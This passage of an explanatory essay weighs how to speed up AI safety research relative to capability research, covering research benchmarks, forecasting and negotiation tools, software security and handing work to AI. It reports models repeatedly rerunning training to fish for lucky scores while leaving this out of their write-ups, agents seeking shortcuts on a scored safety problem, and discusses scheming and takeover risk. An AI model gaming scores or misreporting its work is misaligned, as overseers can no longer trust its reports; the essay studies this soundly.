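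METR's assessment doesn't show whether either condition holds, because it measured capability progress, mostly on tasks with clear answers. But it suggests that safety researchers may have little warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A lab that waits for such a threshold before moving AI labour to safety could start late.

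### What AI can do as a researcher

AI can make researchers much faster without being able to replace them. Experiments that test AI on separate parts of research help show which parts it does well, and therefore how much of safety research it could take over.

AI is now very good at choosing the next experiment when someone else has set the problem and the score. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight unpublished problems typical of frontier capability research. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran them, so programming skill didn't affect the comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much experimental compute to match the best human expert on each problem (an efficiency ratio of 2.3, with a confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost.

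The efficiency of the best models, meaning how quickly they reach good results, has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But their final scores have kept doubling about every 15 months. This pattern would speed up a lab's routine experiments more than its major discoveries.

Models do much worse when they have to find a new method themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each AI had 3,000 hours on a graphics chip. Mostly by adapting older methods, Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

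Both models hid their failure by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its working that the repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up barely mentioned them, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the human method in training but still couldn't match it.

This was capability research, and the reviewers could detect the trick because they had a score and could rerun the training. A safety researcher may have neither a score nor a training run to repeat when judging an argument that an oversight method will work on future models. If models exaggerate in the same way in safety research, people will have to check more of the work, and that would slow safety research more than capability research.

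In a third kind of test, agents received a research question but no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, with six days and $3,000 of model time for each. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both of their papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

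The agents started with ideas much like those of the human researchers, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the problems, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same mistakes when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with it.

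The reviewers may have been harsh, because they knew that AI had written the papers and they had their own answers to the same questions. The test also covered only two papers, and both it and Epoch AI's test used models weaker than the best now available. Still, the results suggest that current agents have trouble deciding whether an answer is good enough and when to start again. Those decisions matter in capability research too, but a capability researcher can often make them by checking a benchmark score.

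### Whether AI has worse judgement about safety research

The closest safety counterpart to TasteVal is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tests whether models can recognise a promising project. Safety researchers scored AI-written research proposals, and models then chose the better proposal from each of 92 pairs. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for another researcher. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were near 50 percent, the rate expected from guessing.

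The test is too small to rank the models reliably, since each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points. The researchers' disagreements may be more informative. Before they discussed the proposals, their preferences matched other researchers' only 53 percent of the time. Discussing the proposals and keeping only strongly confident preferences raised this to 68 percent, and keeping only pairs with clearly different scores raised it to 77 percent. Developers would find it very hard to train a model to judge safety research well if experts agree so little about what good judgement is.

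TASTE and TasteVal do not show that AI is worse at safety research in general, because one tests the choice of a project and the other tests experiments on a project someone has already chosen. Models are poor at choosing projects outside safety too. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had six models write over 90,000 proposals based on research up to 2025, and compared them with what researchers in four fields published in 2026. The models did about as well as people on broad directions but much worse on specific approaches.

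AI can succeed at some kinds of safety research. Anthropic's nine agents beat two human researchers at weak-to-strong supervision, a safety problem with a numerical score. The evidence therefore supports the ten-area forecast on its most important factor. AI labour helps most where someone has chosen a good problem and can score the answers. Capability research has more problems like that, so it is probably speeding up first, but nobody has measured the speed-up of safety research in a way that allows a direct comparison.

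### Changing the order

The simplest response is for people to choose the problems and leave the engineering to AI. Safety researchers could write detailed project plans now and give them to AI agents as the agents improve. This fits the evidence well, since Kirgis and colleagues' agents could build whatever an experiment needed but couldn't judge whether the experiment was worth doing. It also has few side effects, because a plan for testing whether a model is deceptive does little to help anyone train a stronger model.

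Making safety problems easier to check could help more. Researchers could create more exercises like Anthropic's hidden-fault audit, or set up games in which one AI attempts sabotage and another tries to catch it. In the ten-area forecast, each extra point on the average feedback rating for safety research adds 0.29 to safety research's score. Closing the gap would take more than four extra points, or only two if scheming and incentives are left out.

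How much scored safety problems also help capability research depends on the problem. A score for finding a planted fault helps mainly with audits, but an automatic grader for good research would also help labs train better capability researchers. Baig and colleagues offer TASTE only to safety researchers who ask for it, which limits this risk while keeping the benchmark useful. Scores can also mislead. Anthropic's agents looked for shortcuts on the supervision problem, and agents given many scored safety problems could produce many results that raise the scores without making models safer.

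The forecaster also urges safety groups to use AI tools early and to build the software, libraries and datasets that agents need for safety research. General experiment software can also help capability research. To limit this spillover, a group could build only what is specific to safety, such as a library of models with hidden faults, and buy the rest.

Labs could also give safety researchers new models first. The forecaster suggests that a lab use each new model only for safety research for a month before applying it to capability research. Suppose a lab gets a new model every four months and each model doubles the speed of research. Capability researchers would work at the old speed for one of the four months, so the delay would reduce their output by an eighth. Safety researchers would have the new model for all four months.

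Giving safety researchers a new model a month before capability teams requires no new capability, and it directly slows capability research during that month. Unlike a pledge of computing power, early access is fairly easy for outside evaluators to verify, since they could check which teams used the model and when. But safety researchers would be relying on the model when people knew least about its faults, so they would have to start with work they could check. They might also discover better ways to use the model, which capability teams would then have from their first day of access.

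Competition is the bigger obstacle. If CA23 is right that Anthropic leads its rivals by less than a month, the company could lose that lead by unilaterally delaying for a month. A shorter delay would give up less of the lead. If the leading labs agreed to reserve the same period, their relative positions would stay roughly the same.

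## Speeding up particular safety applications

Carlsmith's second reply is to speed up applications especially relevant to safety by building tools on models that are already for sale. Anyone can build such tools, whereas a safety team needs a lab's consent to get new models early. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt developed this idea in detail in their March 2025 essay for the research group Forethought.

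### Tools for judgement, agreement and particular dangers

Some of the tools proponents want sooner would help people see what is coming and decide what to do about it. These include forecasting systems, fact-checkers and AI that helps with hard philosophical questions. Others would help people make agreements and keep them. The rest would deal with particular dangers, for example by automating safety research, protecting a lab's models from theft or spotting a new virus before it spreads widely.

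The tools for making agreements are the least familiar. In a podcast interview about the essay, Vaintrob explained how automated negotiation might work:

1. Each party has an AI delegate that knows the party's priorities and how much it may reveal.
2. The delegates try out a huge number of possible deals with one another. Human negotiators may manage only a few full rounds, because each new proposal takes so much research and discussion.
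3. The delegates bring a deal back to the people they represent, explain how it would affect them, and let them accept or refuse it.

A similar tool could help verify a treaty. Suppose a country wants to prove that it isn't using a data centre for a banned training run, without showing a rival what it does there. The rival could send an AI inspector that it trusts. The inspector would see everything, report only whether the country was keeping the agreement, and then lose its memory of the rest. Both countries would need a way to check that the memory had been erased, and Vaintrob left open how they would do so.

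These tools could also do harm. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt worry that a small group could use them to take and keep power, or that people could use commitment tools to make credible threats. *Defense-favoured coordination design sketches* warns that confidential tools would make price-fixing, crime rings and coup plots easier. It still favours speeding up some versions of the tools, partly because the rest of society could use them to organise against such groups.

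Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect extra effort to make tools arrive modestly sooner. An obviously profitable tool might arrive only weeks or months sooner, but one that few companies have reason to build might arrive many months or even years sooner. Even a short speedup can matter. Suppose a treaty-verification tool would otherwise be ready at the start of 2029, and serious talks are equally likely to begin in any month of 2028. Finishing the tool three months sooner would give it a 25 percent chance of being ready when talks begin, instead of no chance.

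### Four ways to bring a tool forward

Developers can train a model on a task more easily when they have good examples and a reliable way to score the results. A funder could improve negotiation tools by collecting records of deals that worked well for many parties, or by building a benchmark. Researchers who want AI to take over some of their work could save their notes and drafts as training material. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that a prize for better benchmarks might sometimes achieve more than collecting data directly.

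Developers can also improve the software around a model, such as its search tools, instructions and the checks on its answers. Vaintrob recalled an Epoch AI estimate that such improvements, together with fine-tuning, could improve a model's performance as much as using 5 to 30 times as much compute in pretraining. The next generation of models may make the software obsolete, but Vaintrob thought it could be worth building even if it is useful only until then.

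As AI does more of the world's research, the people who allocate compute increasingly decide which fields advance fastest. Persuading a lab or government to reserve compute for treaty verification could therefore achieve a lot. Cotra similarly hopes to redirect AI labour during crunch time.

The remaining obstacles have little to do with AI. Officials may distrust a tool, or their security rules may forbid it. A funder could pay for a better interface, for privacy protections or for an agency to prepare its staff. Vaintrob raised this problem several times in the interview and thought that, because institutions change so slowly, people would regret not starting on it earlier.

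The side effects depend on which of these a project does. An interface for diplomats would do almost nothing for capability research. Software that helps any model plan would help every agent, which is the problem with the safety team's option (d). Records of peace talks are of little use to a capability researcher, but a dataset for automating scientific research might be very useful.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt wanted about 30 percent of the people working on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential, to focus on such tools. Vaintrob later called this a loose number, but thought it would mean roughly five times as many people as were doing so at the time. One attraction is that a group can speed up a useful tool on its own, whereas slowing down a dangerous one usually requires consensus. The drawback is that a single mistaken group can also speed up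 something harmful.

### Peripheral and core applications

How far a new application might shorten timelines depends on how close it is to AI research, according to the first of Forethought's appendices.

Negotiation tools are peripheral, because a better one doesn't help anyone train a model. According to the appendix, such a tool can affect timelines in only two ways. Its success could shorten them by adding to the excitement about AI and attracting investment, and building it could lengthen them by occupying talented people who would otherwise have worked on other kinds of AI. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt expect the net effect to be very small, so the benefits of a well-chosen tool should easily outweigh it. A popular tool also earns money for the lab whose model it uses, which they don't mention, but few safety tools are likely to sell well enough for that to matter.

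Other applications are closer to the core of AI research. If a team automates interpretability research, for example, its methods may also help to automate capability research. For these applications, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think it is necessary to explicitly compare the benefit of having the application sooner with how much better prepared the world would be if nobody pursued it and powerful AI arrived later as a result.

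People who put a high value on delay will reject more of these applications. But Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that however bad someone thinks shorter timelines are, the benefits will probably outweigh the harm in some circumstances. They also expect the case for building the tools to get stronger as AI does more of the world's important work, because going without them will be more harmful.

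One project can include both kinds of work. The news feeds and question lists in a forecasting tool are peripheral, but if its developers invent a better way for agents to search and plan, publishing it can speed up AI in general. The effect on capabilities also depends on what the tool forecasts. A system that predicts elections would do little to help a capability team, but one that predicts which training experiments will succeed could save the team a great deal of compute.

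### Whether the tools would arrive anyway

Some people have the opposite worry, that efforts like these change almost nothing, and the second appendix presents it as a serious concern. Companies may already be building the most useful tools. Where they aren't, a funder's investment may replace money that a company would have spent later. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Vaintrob, pointed out that the displaced investor might then put the money into an unrelated AI application. In that case, the funder would get little extra safety and would in effect have paid for other AI development.

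Better models could also reduce the value of building these tools early. Deep learning made an earlier generation of translation software obsolete, and a new general model could do the same to a specialised negotiation tool. AI may also make the tool so easy to build later that the early work hardly matters. Vaintrob compared some work of this kind to digging a hole by hand when an excavator is on its way.

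Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt agree that very large and lasting speed-ups will be rare. They think a speed-up can still matter if it comes at a crucial time, or if it lasts reasonably long because early progress builds on itself. For instance, a better forecasting tool could produce data for training its successor. They therefore recommend building tools that companies have little incentive to build, and doing work that AI will be slow to automate, such as experiments that require time for living things to grow. Good datasets are also likely to stay useful for longer than software written for one model. A successful demonstration may attract companies to the work instead of displacing them.

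If a tool would have arrived next month anyway, building it now adds little safety benefit, but it can't have shortened timelines much either. The worst projects are those whose safety benefit soon disappears but whose techniques spread to AI in general.

### What a funder could still add to forecasting

Forecasting was one of the essay's main examples, and companies have since provided much of what it recommended. In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and AI systems. It was the first AI to do so, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

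In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. However, four of the ten professionals did better than every individual bot.

Contest prizes are too small to explain much of this progress. Metaculus (2026), for example, offers only $5,000 for its autumn cup. Financial and betting markets pay far more. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes a meeting with a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street* (Roberts, 2026) reports that another company's AI beat Wall Street's estimates of company earnings 40 times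 out of 50.

A safety funder would add little by making forecasts more accurate in general, and any gain would be short-lived. Ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind specialised AI forecasters, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) similarly estimates that good software around a model is worth about nine months of model progress.

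The safety team could now buy most of the forecasting tool it planned to build in option (b). Alexander paid $8 for a forecast that took five minutes and cited 212 sources. At that price, updating forecasts on 200 questions every week would cost about $83,000 a year. The team would still have to choose good questions, give people reasons to trust the answers and get officials to act on them.

*The near-term potential of AI forecasting*, written by an employee of the forecasting company FutureSearch, argues that prediction markets neglect the most valuable questions about AI, which often need a whole research project to answer. Forecasters who compete on accuracy also have little reason to explain their reasoning, so their forecasts are unlikely to persuade anyone with a lot at stake. The post proposes using grants to fund public forecasts with reasoning that readers can check.

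In a small trial, the author had AI turn twelve broad questions about AI strategy into specific ones that future events would settle. One was whether the United States and China would set up a working group to verify AI safety commitments by the end of 2027. The AI produced some good questions, but the author picked the most promising ones by hand and thought one deadline was probably too early.

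Policymakers also need to know what would happen if they acted. Alexander writes that about a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose countries tend to pass laws on reporting AI accidents after they have had several. A forecaster could then correctly say that accidents are more likely next year if a country passes such a law, even if the law prevents some. To isolate the law's effect, the forecaster has to hold other conditions fixed. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team, but at $8 each, AI could forecast them all for about $8,200.

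Nobody can rerun history to check the results, so the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. A safety funder could pay for more such tests, since they are useful to anyone deciding on a policy.

Forecasts of AI progress would be especially useful to safety groups, but they have been unusually poor. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, top forecasters gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by the end of the year, but AI went on to solve one.

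Accuracy may not be the main obstacle to using forecasts. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) argues that a single probability gives a decision-maker little to act on, because people also need to know why an event is likely and what would change its chances. De Neufville works with a forecasting company, but this argument makes commercial accuracy look less important. Option (b) is still worth considering if the team spends its budget on choosing questions about AI risk, publishing the reasoning and helping officials use it, all of which is peripheral to AI research.

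### Prototypes for tools with few buyers

The Future of Life Foundation, which helps start organisations working on AI's risks and benefits, has funded early versions of many such tools. According to Longterm Wiki, it ran a 12-week fellowship from July to October 2025 that paid 30 people $25,000 to $50,000 each to build AI tools for human reasoning.

The fellows produced more than 25 projects, including tools for fact-checking, scenario planning and mediation. One project led to the first AI-written Community Note to win approval. Community Notes are short corrections that users attach to misleading posts on the social network X. Another project surveyed more than 1,000 Americans about AI.

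This is a lot of prototypes for the money, but a prototype doesn't show that anyone has made a better decision. A reply on Forethought's newsletter says that several of the projects are continuing, several of them with support from the foundation, which is unsure whether to run more fellowships. Because most of these tools depend on people adopting them, projects that continue are better evidence of success than the number of prototypes.

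Forethought has tried to give builders a clearer idea of what to build. *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) describes tools that would, for example, track how reliable different sources are or help people make decisions.

### Finding and fixing software flaws

AI that finds flaws in software can help both defenders and attackers. A defender can report a flaw to the program's maintainers, who write a fix, test it and send it to users, while an attacker can use the same flaw to break in. Speeding up the tool therefore improves security only if it helps defenders more than attackers.

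DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, ran a two-year contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. In the August 2025 final, seven systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source software, and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The average cost was about $152 per task. The finalists agreed to publish their systems, which helps maintainers who have little money but also makes the systems available to attackers.

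In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, an attempt to give defenders a head start. It gave selected technology companies and maintainers of important software access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic did not release to the public because the model was so good at finding flaws. The company promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

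A head start helps only if the maintainers can use it in time. Suppose AI finds 1,000 flaws in widely used programs, and attackers get an equally good tool 13 weeks later. If the volunteer maintainers can repair 20 flaws a week, 740 will remain when the attackers start. If a funder pays for more staff and for AI that writes and tests repairs, the maintainers might repair 80 a week and finish just before the attackers start. Users would still have to install the repairs. In this example, money for repairs does more good than money for finding more flaws.

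Vaintrob thought that governments clearly spent too little on software security, and that companies working with dangerous biology might too. Moorhouse doubted that safety funders could add much to such a large industry, since AI companies and governments could afford to spend billions protecting themselves. They could both be right, because labs have strong reasons to pay for their own security, but nobody earns much by repairing a free program that thousands of companies use.

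Software security is also closer to AI research than forecasting is. Training a model to find subtle flaws in code will probably make it better at code in general, and capability research depends heavily on code. A funder can avoid most of this side effect by paying for repairs, or for existing models to check software whose maintainers can't afford the checks.

### Restricting some skills and subsidising others

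Governments could combine support for helpful applications with limits on dangerous ones. A Forethought note explores how an international AI project might do this, though its author describes the note as closer to work in progress than a finished publication.

Most proposals for such a project would give it control of all frontier AI development, often defined by the amount of training compute. The author objects that this would stop companies from building the most helpful AI as well as the most dangerous. The author instead proposes giving the project a monopoly only on training runs that exceed a compute threshold and also aim to produce AI that can meaningfully automate machine learning research or chip design, or create potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. The author worries most about AI R&D because fully automating it could make progress so fast that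 people would have little time to respond to any other danger.

Governments would also encourage AI for forecasting, policy advice, ethical deliberation, deal-making and teaching decision-makers about new technology. They could offer grants and prizes, promise in advance to buy systems that meet a set standard, or build the systems themselves. Countries outside the project would have less reason to race if they could use these tools. Some of the tools would be worth giving even to a rival, since both countries gain if each is better at finding mutually beneficial agreements.

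The author considers two versions of the restriction. In one, companies would need permission for every large training run, and would get it only if they accepted oversight and agreed not to try to improve AI's ability to do AI R&D. In the other, they could train without permission but would break the law if they produced a model that was meaningfully better at AI R&D. The first is more restrictive and the second is riskier.

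Either would apply only to the few companies that can afford such large training runs. Inspectors could test models at intervals during training, or work inside the companies. A company that broke the rules could lose the right to train more models, and its staff could go to prison. The author thinks this could work without an exact list of banned abilities, just as fraud is illegal even though no law can describe every form of it.

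A reader replied that it would be hard to draw a clear line around AI that can do AI R&D. This is a serious problem because much of AI R&D consists of writing and testing software, and coding agents are among the labs' most important products. The author expects companies to comply partly because they could still make large profits from permitted AI. But a rule strict enough to cover general coding would cost them a lot of revenue, and a looser one would still allow many of the skills that speed up AI research. Anthropic's limits on Claude Fable 5.2 suggest that a developer can hold back some narrow research skills, and it might be more realistic to draw the line there.

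The author also worries that other people could fine-tune a permitted model to give it a prohibited ability. Fine-tuning usually takes far less compute than the original training, so it could easily fall below the threshold. A company can watch for this when customers fine-tune a model on the company's servers, but not after it releases the model for anyone to download. The author admits that problems like these may be too difficult to solve. Governments could start funding the helpful tools before anyone knows whether these problems can be solved.

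## Training AI in the reasoning that alignment research needs

Conceptual reasoning is harder to classify than a forecasting tool or a treaty inspector. Alignment researchers need a lot of it, for example to decide what would count as evidence that a model is honest. But capability researchers also need it to think about questions they can't yet test. The case for the safety team's option (c), the philosophy dataset, therefore depends on whether training can improve conceptual reasoning much more than it improves the skills that speed up AI research.

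### The case for improving it before a handoff

Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny set out the main argument in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research. They call a handoff "deferring", and in their version AI systems would also deal with dangers from other sources and make the strategic decisions. They expect competition to push developers towards this, and they think people will eventually be unable to control very capable AI through precautions alone.

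If a handoff has to happen, they would choose AI only slightly more capable than the job requires. Weaker AI is less likely to scheme, easier to oversee and less able to take over if it does scheme. They suggest that AI no cleverer than the best human experts might still run more than 30 times as fast as people.

Besides skill at coding and experiments, AI that does alignment research would need to anticipate safety problems, make good decisions with little evidence, and do sound work on messy questions whose answers nobody can check. Its judgement wouldn't have to be perfect, because the AI could improve its successors' judgement along with their alignment. But if its judgement were too poor, it might do this too slowly or lead its successors astray.

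In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith gives an example of a question that such AI would face. An AI adviser might know that a person will say yes if it presents a choice one way and no if it presents it another way. It can't just ask the person which presentation is fair, because it would have to choose how to present that question too. The AI has to extend people's idea of manipulation to situations they have never faced, in a way they would endorse.

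Better conceptual reasoning could allow a safer handoff. Suppose a handoff requires a conceptual reasoning score of 80, and ordinary training leaves this score 20 points behind a model's general capability. The lab must then build a model with a general capability of 100. If a dataset halves the gap, a model at 90 is good enough, and the lab can spend the time it saves on testing.

This works only if the lab stops at 90. A lab that keeps training until a fixed date still reaches 100, and its model is also better at any scheming that conceptual reasoning helps with. The benefit also shrinks without a handoff, because the time people take to check the AI's work would limit progress more than the AI's reasoning does.

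A summary of the argument on the forum LessWrong gives rough estimates of why having people check everything might be too slow. In its scenario, a careful company has three months before a rival's AI starts to improve itself rapidly, and needs 25 to 125 years of intellectual progress to prepare, so it must work 100 to 500 times faster than usual. AI that thinks 50 times as fast as people could do this if expanding the workforce from 1,000 to 100,000 sped up progress another 10 to 20 times. The summary's guess is that the total speedup might be only tenfold if people check the work. The case for an early handoff to AI is much weaker if governments can slow the rival down.

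The argument also assumes that companies will neglect conceptual reasoning, because it is hard to train and sells less well than coding. Some people doubt that companies will neglect it, since they want to automate science, which also needs conceptual work. Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AI to become capable of good philosophy by default, though he thinks getting it earlier might be important. The benefit of a dataset is therefore getting this ability sooner, as with the tools that Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt want to bring forward.

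### Strategic competence

In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, proposes making AI better at strategy, a related skill. Dai hopes that such an AI could help people arrange a pause in AI development. The AI would itself have to be aligned, but it would not have to solve alignment first. Dai concedes that greater strategic competence could make things worse if the AI were misaligned, because it could use that competence against people.

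In a 2026 LessWrong post that opposes speeding up alignment-relevant skills in general, a critic doubts that this would favour a pause even if the AI were aligned. The labs have the most computing power and may keep their best models to themselves. If AI became good at lobbying, the labs could use it to lobby against a pause more effectively than anyone else could lobby for one.

One commenter, who had helped build a dataset on decision theory, would train AI to judge whether a pause is needed, because that helps whichever side is right. The commenter thought good training material would include pages that make substantive arguments for a pause, but that a dataset of psychological tactics would be risky.

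A model that weighs evidence better would be useful to a minister who wants to know how dangerous AI is, and a lab couldn't easily turn that skill into an argument for a false conclusion. But the model would help only if the minister asked it and believed its answer. A model's strategic skill could help a company's leaders or a government seize power illegitimately. Oversight of the AI would be a poor defence, because the people misusing it might control the safeguards.

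Waiting is also dangerous. A commenter on *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* asks what happens if AI becomes better than people in most areas while its philosophy remains poor or distorted. By then it might be too late to pause.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

To improve conceptual reasoning, researchers first have to measure it. In August 2026, researchers at Redwood and Anthropic published three benchmarks for it and combined them into one score. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) argue in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that much of the work of reducing AI risk is conceptual. Cooper points out on LessWrong that this work often concerns AI more capable than any human, which has no obvious precedent, and that people may have to get some of it right the first time.

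| Benchmark | Share of the index | What a model does | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | 60% | Rates arguments against a stated position | 1,461 arguments about 560 positions |
| ACCoRD | 20% | Gives probabilities and preferences that should fit together | 567 checked constraints |
| DTBench | 20% | Answers multiple-choice questions in decision theory | 407 questions |

LMCA compares a model's rating of how good a particular argument is with an expert's rating, which avoids having to decide who is right about a philosophical question. Cooper rated nearly all the arguments using a detailed rubric, and other researchers also rated some of them. Four to six people independently rated a set of about 50 arguments and then spent seven to eight hours discussing them.

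ACCoRD tests whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. Suppose a model gives a 20 percent chance that the leading labs will agree to a pause by 2030, and another copy, asked separately, gives a 25 percent chance that they will agree to one and keep it. The two answers can't both be right, because agreeing to a pause and keeping it can't be more likely than agreeing to it. Consistent answers can still be wrong, though. A model that answered 50 percent to both questions would pass.

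DTBench covers situations where someone can predict what the AI will do, or where the AI deals with a near copy of itself. In an invented example, an AI and its exact copy each choose whether to share or keep some money. They get $3 each if both share and $1 each if both keep. If only one shares, it gets nothing and the other gets $5.

Causal decision theory recommends keeping, because the AI's choice can't affect what its copy does, and keeping pays more whatever the copy does. Evidential decision theory recommends sharing, because the copy will almost certainly make the same choice, so the AI should expect $3 for sharing and $1 for keeping. A model can work out what each theory recommends without settling which theory is correct. Another 130 questions test the model's own attitudes to such cases, but Cooper and colleagues leave them out of the index.

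On each benchmark, random guessing scores 0 and the highest possible score is 100. Experts' ratings differ somewhat, so even an ideal judge would probably score only about 85 on LMCA. Perfect answers on the other two would score about 100. The realistic maximum for the index is therefore 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100, or 91.

The best model in August, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1. Most of the 17-point gap comes from judging arguments and staying consistent, since the best models already answer almost every DTBench question correctly (98 percent for Claude Fable 5, for instance).

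LMCA scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that models will start to reach the benchmark's limit about a year after publication. If so, a dataset that only makes models better at rating short arguments would give safety researchers a head start of months. Models may take longer to get better at writing good arguments, or at noticing that a whole research plan rests on a bad one. LMCA can already test argument writing, using a second model that rates the arguments with the help of human examples, but the index doesn't yet include those results.

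LMCA also depends heavily on one person's judgement. This may be unavoidable for a first benchmark, and Cooper and colleagues found that experts agreed with one another much more than with the models. But experts can disagree about larger questions, as they did in TASTE, so a model could become very good at LMCA and still disagree with many experts about what to work on.

Cooper and colleagues want to improve the relevant skills selectively, so that AI can do safety work early "relative to high-risk capabilities". They don't estimate how much training on such material would also improve AI research. Their results give slight evidence that these skills can vary separately from other capabilities. Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash were their companies' best models on many other benchmarks, but none was its company's best on this index. Over the longer run, however, conceptual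 reasoning has improved along with other capabilities. The comparison also has the same weakness as other correlations across finished models.

### Whether both kinds of research have the same bottlenecks

The LessWrong critic thinks a clean separation is unlikely. Today's models have poor judgement about what to believe, struggle with messy conceptual problems and become unreliable when there is no correct answer to check against. These weaknesses hold back alignment research, and the critic argues that they also hold back AI R&D. Someone inventing a new design for language models, or a way for models to keep learning after training, has to choose between vague ideas before any experiment can show which is best.

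The dataset builder replies that creativity in AI research comes mostly from a different kind of training. When a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and many machine learning problems, a developer can have a model make a huge number of attempts and reward the one in a billion that contains a clever new idea. In philosophy, nobody can reliably identify that one answer, and the developer would be more likely to reward noise or answers that trick the grader. A lab that wanted more inventive AI researchers would therefore be unlikely to start with philosophy.

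This is a good answer for research that produces a score. A new design may begin as a vague idea, but a lab can train a small model with it and see whether it predicts text better. The answer is weaker for choosing what to test. Kirgis and colleagues' agents couldn't tell when their evidence was too weak, and a model trained to judge arguments might do better at that. Some overlap therefore remains in research judgement, where capability researchers also lack quick feedback.

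Another commenter asked how human-level philosophy would lead to something like the next attention mechanism, the part of a language model that compares words. The commenter thought progress in capabilities depends more on narrow engineering skills, such as running post-training at scale. The critic answered that, for AI R&D, training in safety strategy alone was less of a worry than a general ability to reason without correct answers to check against, which could help models find promising research directions.

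That concession makes the choice of subject important. Some philosophical questions are about what people should value, such as what an AI's goals should be. Getting better at them has little to do with predicting which training method will work. Other conceptual questions have factual answers that nobody can test yet, such as whether an oversight method will still work on a much more capable model. Training an AI on these questions is more likely to help capability researchers, who make similar predictions about methods and models.

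Unfortunately, alignment research needs a lot of the second kind. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes running alignment experiments from conceptual research and from work to make a particular system more aligned. He counts benchmark design as conceptual research because it is often the hardest part of an experiment, and AI could automate the rest without it. A model that could invent a good measure of honesty would greatly help alignment researchers, but the same ability might help a capability team design a better measure of planning.

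The dataset builder used Ainu, an endangered language, to illustrate how a skill can be easy to improve alone even when it overlaps with others. Training a model on Ainu could make it much better at debating ethics in Ainu without making it much better at debating ethics in English, because the model already has the general skill and only needs to learn to use it in a new setting. Philosophy might work similarly. While building the decision theory dataset, the builder saw older Claude models justify a choice with claims like "0>1", although the models didn't seem to make such mistakes in ordinary mathematics. A few examples might be enough to fix this.

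This also answers the critic's question of how philosophy could be easy to improve if it overlaps with general capability and companies have already found all the easy gains there. Easy gains can remain in a setting that companies haven't trained for. But the Ainu comparison fits some philosophical faults better than others. It fits a model that can do arithmetic but makes mistakes when a question mentions decision theory. It fits less well if a model can't recognise a weak argument on any subject, because that model lacks the general skill, and fixing that would probably help it elsewhere.

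### Datasets and techniques

The critic's second argument is that a successful method will spread beyond the tasks safety researchers first use it for. If a new way of training or prompting makes a model better at philosophy, a lab can try it on research planning a week later. The critic cites step-by-step prompting and the training experiments with logic puzzles, and asks for an example of a narrow skill that someone improved without finding a more general method.

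The two sides mostly agree about general techniques. The dataset builder accepts that techniques spread by default and doesn't think inventing general ones is the best use of a safety researcher's time. Other researchers, or a later Claude model, would probably discover a broadly useful technique anyway. But researchers could make AI better at philosophy in many ways that don't require a new technique, such as recording philosophers' discussions, building a benchmark, or doing the tedious work of adapting an existing training method.

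One such method is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one model grades another's answers and the developer rewards those with high grades. To use it for philosophy, someone has to write thousands of questions and tell the grader what makes an argument good. Capability researchers need this method less for mathematics, where they can reward correct answers directly.

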